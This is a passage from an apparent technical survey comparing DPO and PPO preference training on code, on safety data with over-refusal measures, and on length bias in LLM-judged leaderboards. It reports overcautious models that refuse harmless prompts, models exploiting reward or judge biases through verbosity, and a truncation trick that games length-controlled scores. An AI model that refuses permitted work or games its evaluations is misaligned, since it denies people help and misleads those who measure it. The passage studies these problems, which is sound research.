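The model in the second row gives the preferred response 90% of the time, yet it has a higher loss than the model in the third row, which gives $y_3$ about 90% of the time. The models in the last two rows have the same loss. Only PPO's KL penalty differs between them, and it is infinite for the model that favours $y_3$.

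Theorem 4.1 generalises the comparison. Let $\Pi_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ be the set of models that PPO can produce by maximising the KL-penalised objective with some reward model fitted to a preference dataset, and let $\Pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ be the set of models that minimise the DPO loss on the same dataset. Then $\Pi_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is a proper subset of $\Pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$. The proof uses the formula that converts a model into an implied reward. The reward implied by a PPO solution fits the preference data as well as possible, so the solution also minimises the DPO loss. The three-response example gives a DPO solution outside $\Pi_{\mathrm{PPO}}$.

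The theorem assumes that both methods reach exact optima, and it does not predict which of DPO's many solutions training will find. The word "proper" also depends on the zero reference probability in the example. If the reference model gives every response some probability, and the reward model can be any function, the proof's formula works in reverse. Any model that minimises the DPO loss implies a reward that fits the data, and PPO with that reward returns the same model. For example, with reference probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and $\beta=0.1$, PPO will produce the bad model, which puts 0.9 on $y_3$, if the reward model scores $y_3$ only 0.61 higher than $y_1$.

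So with real language models, PPO's protection depends partly on the reward model scoring unseen responses sensibly. Xu and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO, which applied the KL penalty to its own samples, kept their probabilities low.

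Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the DPO loss can reach its minimum with nearly all the probability on responses outside the data, even when the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. Increasing $\beta$ slows the shift towards these responses but does not change where it ends. Their proof assumes that no response appears in two pairs and that each response has its own parameter. A language model shares its parameters across responses, so its probabilities may shift less freely. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the problem to a simplification in DPO's regulariser. Restoring the full regulariser fixes the problem, but it sums over all possible responses, so in practice it needs an approximation.

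If probability had moved to programs outside the data, one would expect meaningless snippets like those on CodeContests. Tracking the log-probabilities of the training programs during that run would have tested this directly. The theorem doesn't cover the experiment, because it assumes a reward model fitted to the same preference data, whereas PPO's reward on CodeContests came from running tests.

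### Different programs and different feedback

During PPO training, the model wrote its own programs and received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training made 16 passes over the problems. DPO training on CodeContests made one pass over correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. The runs therefore differed in who wrote the programs, whether feedback covered the model's own mistakes, and how long training lasted.

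Some evidence suggests that the distance between the model and its training programs matters. On APPS, Xu and colleagues also trained the 13B model without the SFT step, which leaves it further from the preference data. Without that step, DPO's average pass@5 fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell from 15.1% to 13.8%. They found a similar sensitivity on a safety dataset.

Iterative DPO on APPS may only partly remove the main objection. The model wrote its own programs and the same tests labelled them, but it wrote only five per problem, and when none passed, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. The 34B SFT model, with five attempts, solved 38.6% of the introductory test problems and 10.1% of the interview ones. If the training problems were about as hard, most pairs matched a dataset solution against one of the model's failed programs. The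 model can lower the DPO loss on such pairs by learning to recognise the dataset's style, even if it doesn't learn to write correct code. This might explain the large drop at 7B, where the model would have needed the dataset's solutions most often, but not why the 34B model dropped more than the 13B one.

*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of only 5.16 tests per training problem in APPS. So few tests can easily miss a bug, so the feedback was less reliable than Xu and colleagues suggested when they called it nearly perfect. Jiao, Guo and colleagues trained a 7B DeepSeek-Coder model with a variant of DPO that also learns from partial solutions. With the original tests, the model scored 16.9% on APPS, against 15.4% for SFT. With about ten machine-generated tests per problem, it scored 17.4%, although only 63% of those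 tests agreed with a known correct program. When the researchers cut the generated tests to no more than the original number, the score fell to 14.8%, below SFT. Weak labels can therefore turn a gain from DPO into a loss. But Xu and colleagues used the same APPS tests for PPO, so poor tests alone cannot explain why only DPO failed in their experiments.

The DPO loss may also suit code poorly. When one model writes both programs in a pair, they often share most of their text. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) argues that DPO then penalises correct code that follows the actual error, and needs a lot of data to compensate. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues the opposite, that test rewards are too coarse and DPO makes finer distinctions. But in one of its examples, DPO's implied reward gives different scores to two programs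 that compute the same thing, so these finer distinctions are not necessarily useful.

### Later results with DPO on code

Jiao and colleagues also ran standard DPO without the dataset's solutions as a fallback. Every preferred program came from the model and passed all the original tests. With one attempt per problem, the model's APPS score rose from 15.4% after SFT to 16.3% after DPO. Its score fell from 37.8% to 36.2% on introductory problems, but rose from 11.6% to 13.3% on interview problems and from 4.1% to 5.3% on competition problems. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of contest problems, the score stayed at 22.9%. DPO had a small benefit at best in these tests, but it did not cause performance to collapse.

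The base model may be part of the reason. In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train several code models on their own programs, which were labelled using generated tests. Two of the models came from the same instruction-tuning project, OpenCodeInterpreter, but had different base models. The DeepSeek-based model's average score over four benchmarks rose from 71.8 to 74.9. The average for the model based on Code Llama, the family that Xu and colleagues used, went from 64.9 to 64.7.

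A closer replication comes from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*. They ran DPO and PPO in one code base from the same SFT model, with DeepSeek 6.7B as the base, and kept each method's best score over five epochs. The scores are for one attempt per problem:

| | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
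| DPO | 78.4 | 73.7 | 23.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 78.1 | 74.8 | 23.8 |
| PPO | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, several responses per prompt | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |

DPO improved on SFT by 7.8 points on the contest problems, although the earlier result gave reason to expect a failure. Standard PPO matched DPO on the two easier benchmarks and led by 2.2 points on LeetCode, a difference of about four of its 160 problems. With several responses per prompt, PPO's lead on LeetCode grew to 6.8 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +16 points for that lead, so the contest result favours PPO but is not conclusive.

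This comparison is fairer than the one on CodeContests, but it isn't perfectly matched. PPO used a learned reward model instead of tests, and for LeetCode it trained on 1,000 problems while DPO's pairs covered 400. The researchers also picked the two most dissimilar programs for each pair, which may have avoided the problem that shared text causes in DPO training.

Gehring and colleagues confirmed that PPO with test rewards can improve results on CodeContests, though they did not run DPO. Their model had three attempts at each problem and could revise its program after seeing the public test results. Training raised the test score of Llama 3.1 70B from 27.5% to 40.1%. When the model generated 100 programs and could submit ten of them, the score rose much less, from 50.3% to 54.5%. Even before this training, Llama 3.1 70B solved more than twice as many problems as the PPO-trained Code Llama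 34B had, with a tenth of the samples.

None of these studies retrained Code Llama 34B on the CodeContests pairs, so it is still unknown whether a lower learning rate or stopping training earlier would have prevented the score of zero.

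## Safety training: harm rates and helpfulness

Xu and colleagues found that DPO eliminated the starting model's ability to solve programming contest problems. They also found that DPO made a model safer, but how much safer depended on the training data. Its safety rate ranged from 55.4% to 95.8% on versions of one dataset, while PPO reached 99.5%. These runs are a useful test of the claim that offline methods lag on safety, because PPO's 2.3-point average lead in Ivison and colleagues' experiments came from a single dataset.

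### Two labels and two scoring models

The dataset, SafeRLHF, has over 30,000 entries, each with a question and two answers. According to *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the two answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can differ. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal does for harmlessness.

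Dai and colleagues fitted one model to each ranking. The reward model scores helpfulness in the usual Bradley-Terry way. The cost model scores harm, and its loss on a pair of answers is

$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1$ is the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above that of the other answer. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe ones below it. A safe answer with a cost of −3 adds 0.05 to the loss, and one with a cost of +3 adds 3.05.

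*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that this kind of model has to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. This is true of the first term, but the other terms still keep both costs below zero, so the objection applies more to the size of the cost than to its sign. Average costs of −11 and −12 may not reflect any difference in harm.

Xu and colleagues used these two models only for evaluation. They reported average helpfulness relative to Beaver, the official Safe RLHF model, along with average cost and a safety rate, which is apparently the share of answers with a cost below zero. For training, they merged the labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

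### How the data changed DPO's safety rate

All the models in this table are versions of Llama 2 7B. The starting model had gone through SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

| | Helpfulness | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after SFT on safe answers | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
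| Same, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after SFT on safe answers | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

Fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe answers before DPO added 16.4 points to the safety rate. Xu and colleagues attributed this to a closer match between the model and the preference data, but fine-tuning on safe answers also teaches the model to answer safely. The SFT model in their main results, apparently the one fine-tuned on these answers, has a safety rate of 52.1%, so fine-tuning alone may have raised the rate by about 10 points before DPO.

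Dropping the pairs in which both answers were unsafe added another 9 points. In those pairs, the merged label marks the less harmful answer as preferred, so DPO raises the likelihood of a harmful answer relative to a worse one. Dropping the pairs in which both answers were safe, the only pairs in which the label reflected helpfulness, added another 15 points but lowered helpfulness by 5.3.

Iterative DPO started from the model trained with SFT on safe answers. The first round, which is offline, reached a safety rate of 86.7%. Later rounds are semi-online, and after the second round the safety rate matched PPO's.

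### Parity in safety, but not in helpfulness

The 0.4-point difference in safety rate between iterative DPO and PPO is too small to matter, and the rate has little room to improve once nearly every answer counts as safe. The helpfulness scores were much further apart, at −2.96 for iterative DPO and +1.69 for PPO. Read literally as Bradley-Terry scores, a gap of 4.65 implies that people would prefer the more helpful answer 99% of the time. Reward models are rarely that well calibrated, but the gap is clearly not negligible. The pattern was similar with Llama 1 7B, where iterative DPO had a safety rate of 100.0% and helpfulness of −2.79, against 98.6% and +0.66 for PPO.

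Iterative DPO steadily improved the safety rate, but after every round the model scored lower on helpfulness than the original Alpaca-tuned model.

The main comparison in the paper sets DPO on the fully filtered pairs against PPO on all of them. An appendix gives results for PPO on the filtered data too, which allows a closer match:

| Training pairs | DPO: helpfulness, safety rate | PPO: helpfulness, safety rate |
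|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62, 71.8% | 1.69, 99.5% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46, 80.8% | 5.88, 92.6% |
| Without pairs of two safe answers either | −2.86, 95.8% | −8.04, 94.9% |

PPO led on both measures in the first two rows. On the fully filtered pairs, DPO was slightly safer and much more helpful, and its average cost was lower (−6.82 against −4.51). Xu and colleagues found that this PPO model often declined to answer. They attribute this to its reward model having learned only about safety, since refusing is always safe. PPO can find that option by sampling and then exploit it, whereas DPO learns only from the recorded answers.

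The filtering that raised DPO's safety rate therefore lowered PPO's. The PPO models in the last two rows differ by 2.3 points in safety rate but by almost 14 in helpfulness, so the safety rate alone is not enough to compare them.

### Refusals and XSTest

Many SafeRLHF questions are harmful, and annotators rank refusals lower on helpfulness even when refusing is right. A low helpfulness score on SafeRLHF therefore doesn't prove that a model refuses too much. XSTest measures needless refusals directly with its harmless prompts.

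*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts made from them, often by changing a few words, such as "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral 7B fully refused only 0.8%, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

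Safety training can make needless refusals much more common. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested DirectRefusal, which fine-tunes a model to refuse without reasoning first. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, it reduced the rate of harmful responses to StrongREJECT's harmful requests from 66.5% to 11.8%, but raised the rate of refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 5.2% to 83.6%.

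Averaging harm and refusal rates can also hide excessive refusal, so the separate rates are more informative. Lee and colleagues compute a safety score as the mean of three harm rates and the XSTest refusal rate, where lower is better. A model that refused everything would score 25%, which is better than every method they list for Qwen3-0.6B, including their own at 29.7%.

DPO can increase or decrease needless refusals. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO with a standard way of selecting pairs reached 100% safety, but accuracy on harmless prompts fell as low as 51.8%. In a study of Hausa, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), adding DPO after SFT reduced false refusals to 11% while the model still refused every harmful prompt. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that all the aligned models it tested had high refusal rates on a harder set of harmless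 questions from OR-Bench. None of these experiments included an online method, so they don't show whether fresh responses would have helped.

### Offline and online safety training since 2025

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with GRPO on Qwen3-8B and measured needless refusals. It also tested ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues' offline method. ThinkSafe tells a frozen copy of the starting model that a prompt is harmful and should be refused, then keeps the answers that a safety classifier accepts. It fine-tunes the model once on those answers and the model's ordinary answers to harmless prompts. All numbers below are percentages, and lower is better.

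| | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 | 4.5 | 38.4 | 0.4 |
| + DPO | 31.9 | 2.9 | 34.9 | 2.0 |
| + GRPO | 27.7 | 2.2 | 30.1 | 2.0 |
| + ThinkSafe | 9.1 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 0.4 |
| + GRPO | 18.8 | 7.7 | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| + ThinkSafe | 27.1 | 26.5 | 21.2 | 1.6 |

On Qwen3-8B, GRPO produced somewhat fewer harmful responses than DPO on all three benchmarks, and the two methods had the same rate of needless refusals. The published rates are consistent with test sets of about 600, 313 and 2,000 prompts. At those sizes, and assuming the responses are independent, only the WildJailbreak difference is clearly larger than sampling noise, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 8 percentage points. On StrongREJECT, the two methods differ by two responses.

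ThinkSafe's lead over GRPO on this model was several times larger than GRPO's lead over DPO, although ThinkSafe sampled all its training data before training began. When Chen and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GPT-6 and with human annotators, ThinkSafe's average safety error stayed near 5% and GRPO's near 16.5%. These checks matter because ThinkSafe filters its data with Llama-Guard-3, the same classifier Chen and colleagues first used to judge harm, which could have biased the scores in its favor. In the original ThinkSafe experiments, Lee and colleagues also report better safety than GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, in about one-seventh of the time.

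The ranking changed on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, where GRPO had lower harm rates than ThinkSafe. But the GRPO model refused a quarter of XSTest's safe prompts, while the ThinkSafe model refused 1.6%. Which model is better depends on how much a needless refusal matters compared with a harmful answer.

Chen and colleagues also offer a reason why online training can stall on safety. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both safe and unsafe responses. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the chance of getting such a group of $G$ responses is

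$$P_{\mathrm{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

If each response has probability $p=0.01$ of being safe, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one safe response is under 8%. In preliminary experiments, half of the groups were entirely unsafe. Sampling from the current model is a disadvantage in this case, because the model seldom produces the behavior the reward is supposed to reinforce. A fixed dataset can contain a safe answer for every prompt. ThinkSafe gets such answers from the model itself by changing the instruction.

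Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) matched the methods more closely in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They took a Qwen 2.5 1.5B model that had gone through a short SFT stage and trained it further with SFT, DPO or GRPO, using the same prompts and similar compute. They then measured how often each model withstood HarmBench attacks and how often it complied with XSTest's safe prompts. GRPO gave the best trade-off between the two, which is probably the most direct support for an online advantage in these recent studies.

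That advantage depended on the choice of prompts and rewards. When Kim and colleagues ran GRPO on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly saturated, responses became short, and the model refused harmless questions too. They fixed this by adding harmless and ambiguous prompts and a separate reward for completing the task. The PPO model trained on fully filtered SafeRLHF pairs failed in a similar way.

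*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV et al., 2025) also reports an advantage for online training. After the same number of training steps, its GRPO model had lower attack success rates than DPO on several benchmarks and up to 6.6% fewer false refusals. Both methods started from an uncensored Llama 3.1 8B model and used the same harmful prompts. However, DPO's preferred answers came from Meta's own safety-tuned model, while GRPO learned from a rubric of 167 questions and had the model revise each draft before answering. The source of the responses is therefore only one of several differences between the two methods.

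PPO's lead can also be unstable. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained models towards and away from a preference, then used the difference in their weights to steer another model. The steered model balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better with PPO than with DPO, but tended to be too cautious. Across three random seeds, the weight differences for helpfulness had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with DPO and only 0.257 with PPO. Different weights can produce similar behavior, but the low similarity is still a reason not to rely on one PPO run.

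### How much of the lag remains

When Xu and colleagues trained the Alpaca-tuned model on all the SafeRLHF pairs, DPO's safety rate was 44.1 points below PPO's. Adding SFT on safe answers before both methods reduced the gap to 27.8 points. One round of DPO on the model's own answers narrowed it to 12.9, and a second round closed it. Mismatched data therefore probably account for most of DPO's lag, though the SFT step and the new labels also contributed.

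Training on a model's own answers is not always enough to make it refuse harmful requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) ran DPO on a small Portuguese model, using pairs that an earlier version had generated. In training, the model learned to rank refusals above harmful answers almost perfectly, yet it refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts when it wrote freely. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain zero refusals. A model can learn to rank a refusal above a harmful answer without becoming likely to begin a refusal itself.

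A safety rate near 100% does not show the difference in helpfulness between iterative DPO and PPO. A low harm rate can also overstate the benefit of either method if the model is just refusing more requests.

The remaining lag is in helpfulness at a similar level of safety, and stale responses don't seem to explain it. Iterative DPO trained on newer responses but was less helpful than ordinary DPO trained on the original data with the pairs of two unsafe answers removed. The loss, the labels or the tuning could be responsible. PPO may also have benefited because its reward model was trained on the same kind of annotations as the model that scored helpfulness. Running XSTest on the iterative DPO and PPO models would at least show how much of the difference comes from needless refusals.

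## Length and style on leaderboards judged by language models

In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, PPO beat DPO by 10.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, one of its largest leads. Lambert warned against trusting such scores blindly because the PPO models were too verbose. How much of such a lead reflects better answers depends partly on how the benchmark treats length.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people had typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. In AlpacaEval 2, the evaluated model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It receives the two answers in random order and returns the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

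AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because the data they analyzed showed that people had biases similar to the judge's. But according to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model builders could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

### The same model told to be brief or detailed

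Dubois and colleagues measured the effect of length by adding one sentence to the prompt, instructing the model either to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. Each cell below gives the raw win rate and then the length-controlled win rate, both in percent. The length-controlled rate uses the correction described in the next subsection.

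| | Brief | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9, 41.9 | 50.0, 50.0 | 64.3, 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7, 23.0 | 18.3, 23.7 | 24.6, 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4, 21.6 | 15.8, 30.2 | 23.2, 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2, 18.2 | 15.7, 25.3 | 24.4, 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4, 15.8 | 9.2, 19.3 | 12.8, 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own normal answers varied by 41 points. Claude 2.1 scored below Mixtral with the normal prompt, but when asked for detail, it scored 6 points above Mixtral's normal score. These differences arose without any training, yet they are larger than many that researchers report between preference-training methods.

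### The length-control regression

The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues obtain it by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's answer $z_m$ to the baseline's answer $z_b$ is

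$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b))}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the model's general strength relative to the baseline.

The second term is the effect of length. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the length differences of all models on the same scale, and the tanh makes each further increase in length count for less. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76, and an answer three standard deviations longer gets 0.995. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for this model.

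In the third term, $\gamma_x$ describes how difficult an instruction is for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ describes how much that difficulty affects the comparison. Dubois and colleagues estimate $\gamma_x$ once, using all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change existing scores.

To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the remaining predictions. Here is an example with invented numbers. A long-winded model has $\theta_m-\theta_b=-0.5$, $\phi_{m,b}=1$ and $\psi_m-\psi_b=0.5$, and the benchmark has only three instructions:

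| Instruction | $\gamma_x$ | Extra length, in standard deviations | Predicted win rate | Same, with length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 71.2% | 50.0% |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| C | −1 | 0.5 | 36.9% | 26.9% |
| Average | | | 54.9% | 38.2% |

For instruction A, the sum inside $\sigma$ is $-0.5+0.905+0.5=0.905$, which gives 71.2%. Without the length term, the sum is 0, which gives 50%. The model has a raw win rate of 54.9% against the baseline, but it would lose at equal length.

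The correction changed the order of the real leaderboard in the same way. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. An open model trained with DPO, whose answers were each the best of 16 generated and about 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

### How far to trust the correction

Dubois and colleagues checked the corrected scores against users' votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for the increase was 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05. The leaderboard also covers models of very different strengths, with length-controlled win rates from about 2% to 50%, so a metric could rank them almost perfectly and still put two versions of one model, trained with DPO and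 PPO, in the wrong order.

The regression assumes that length is a nuisance whose effect should be removed, and that extra length has the same effect on every instruction, so that a longer proof and a longer greeting gain equally. The data are also observational, because the model was not asked to write both short and long answers to the same instruction. The estimate of $\phi$ therefore comes from comparing instructions on which the model happened to write more with those on which it wrote less. If a model writes more when it has more to say, some of its quality will look like an effect of length.

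The regression can also correct too little for length. If every answer is several standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh value is always close to 1, and the regression can hardly separate the length term from the model's general strength. A small penalty on $\phi$ then causes the regression to attribute most of their combined effect to general strength, so a uniformly wordy model could keep much of its length bonus.

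That penalty limits a form of cheating that Dubois and colleagues found. Someone could cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and the regression would then attribute the poor results to length. This trick turned a raw win rate of 3.7% into a length-controlled win rate of 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates on longer and shorter answers, did far worse, with the same kind of trick gaining 40.8 points.

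The results for brief and detailed prompts suggest that the correction works unevenly. GPT-4 Turbo's range fell from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's nearly disappeared. Claude 2.1's range fell only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 5 to 6, although the range shrank relative to the model's score. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a more detailed answer can be better.

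### Why DPO lengthens answers

Preference data only slightly favor longer responses. In the HH-RLHF dialogue data, the preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. Yet Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on these data with DPO wrote responses about twice as long as those in the dataset. The same happened on a summarization dataset. Responses were longer when $\beta$ was smaller, which allowed the model to move further from its starting point.

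Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute part of the problem to the DPO loss. The gap in implicit reward between a preferred and a rejected response is a difference between two sums over tokens:

$$\Delta=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w^t\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^t\mid x)}-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l^t\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^t\mid x)}$$

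Here each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it, and a longer response contributes more terms to the sum of log-probabilities. Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.1. If the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, then $\Delta=1$ and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better. If the lengths are swapped, $\Delta=-1$ and the loss rises to 1.31.

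Lu and colleagues conclude that pairs with a longer preferred response have too much influence on training. The equations only partly support this. A longer response adds more tokens to the gradient, but DPO also multiplies each pair's update by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which gets smaller as $\Delta$ grows. In the invented example, this multiplier is 0.27 for the pair with the longer preferred response and 0.73 for the other, so the net effect has to be measured.

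To measure it, they took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred response was always longer than the rejected one and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2 13B on each set with DPO and with SamPO, their variant of DPO, which randomly samples the same number of tokens from both responses before computing the sums.

| Average over five benchmarks | DPO | SamPO |
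|---|---|---|
| Preferred response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The starting model scored 49.7. DPO on the pairs with shorter preferred responses made it much worse, and its IFEval score fell from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO avoided most of that damage when trained on the same pairs, which is good evidence that the way DPO sums over tokens matters. The low DPO score alone would be weaker evidence, because these pairs may also differ from the others in content.

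Park and colleagues explain the longer answers differently. They found little or no correlation between DPO's implicit reward and response length on the training data, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in the reward on the model's own responses. They conclude that DPO models exploit errors in the implicit reward outside its training data, much as PPO can exploit a reward model.

Some of this correlation may arise simply because log-ratios are summed over tokens. When a model samples its own responses, the average log-ratio of each token is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so the sum tends to grow with length even if the model has not learned to prefer long answers. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. The two explanations are also linked, since both involve summing log-ratios over more tokens.

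On HH-RLHF, DPO made answers nearly twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point. A version of DPO with a length penalty improved more slowly but kept improving, and after two epochs it had a higher win rate with answers about half as long.

### Why training with a reward model lengthens answers

PPO can learn to write longer answers if the reward model favors them, even though it doesn't use DPO's sum over tokens as its reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by users' votes, and RLCD contains synthetic conversations.

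The researchers measured how much of the increase in reward came from length by grouping responses into 20-token length ranges and comparing PPO with the starting model within each range. Then they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. The table shows win rates against the starting model, as judged by a panel of language models.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
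|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight SFT responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the improvement in reward came from longer responses. On all three datasets, training with a reward based only on response length produced win rates within 2 points of those from the learned reward model, so a researcher could not have told from win rates alone which model had learned from human preferences.

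However, longer answers don't always win. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. PPO with the length reward had a higher win rate with an average of only 118 tokens, so it must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, which made descriptive writing an easier way to lengthen answers. Without the penalty, the length-rewarded model's win rate was 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

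The reward models' scores had correlations with length of between 0.55 and 0.72. Balancing the training pairs by length reduced the correlation to about zero on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell by 8 to 9 points. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. Another change to reward-model training lowered the correlation on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35 without reducing accuracy.

Both offline and online training can therefore produce longer answers, though in different ways. A raw win rate could favor either one, depending on the data, the reward model and the strength of the KL penalty.

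### Remedies during training

Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that DPO is meant to optimize, which adds $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to $\Delta$ in the loss. With $\alpha=0.01$, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 to $\Delta$, so the update is smaller, as if the pair were already partly learned. The update is larger when the preferred response is shorter. With $\beta$ held fixed, the penalty made answers much shorter and did not significantly change the win rate. Among models with answers of similar length, the penalized ones had win rates almost 20% higher on dialogue and about 15% higher on summarization.

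SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced as a simpler alternative to DPO, replaces the sum over tokens with an average and drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

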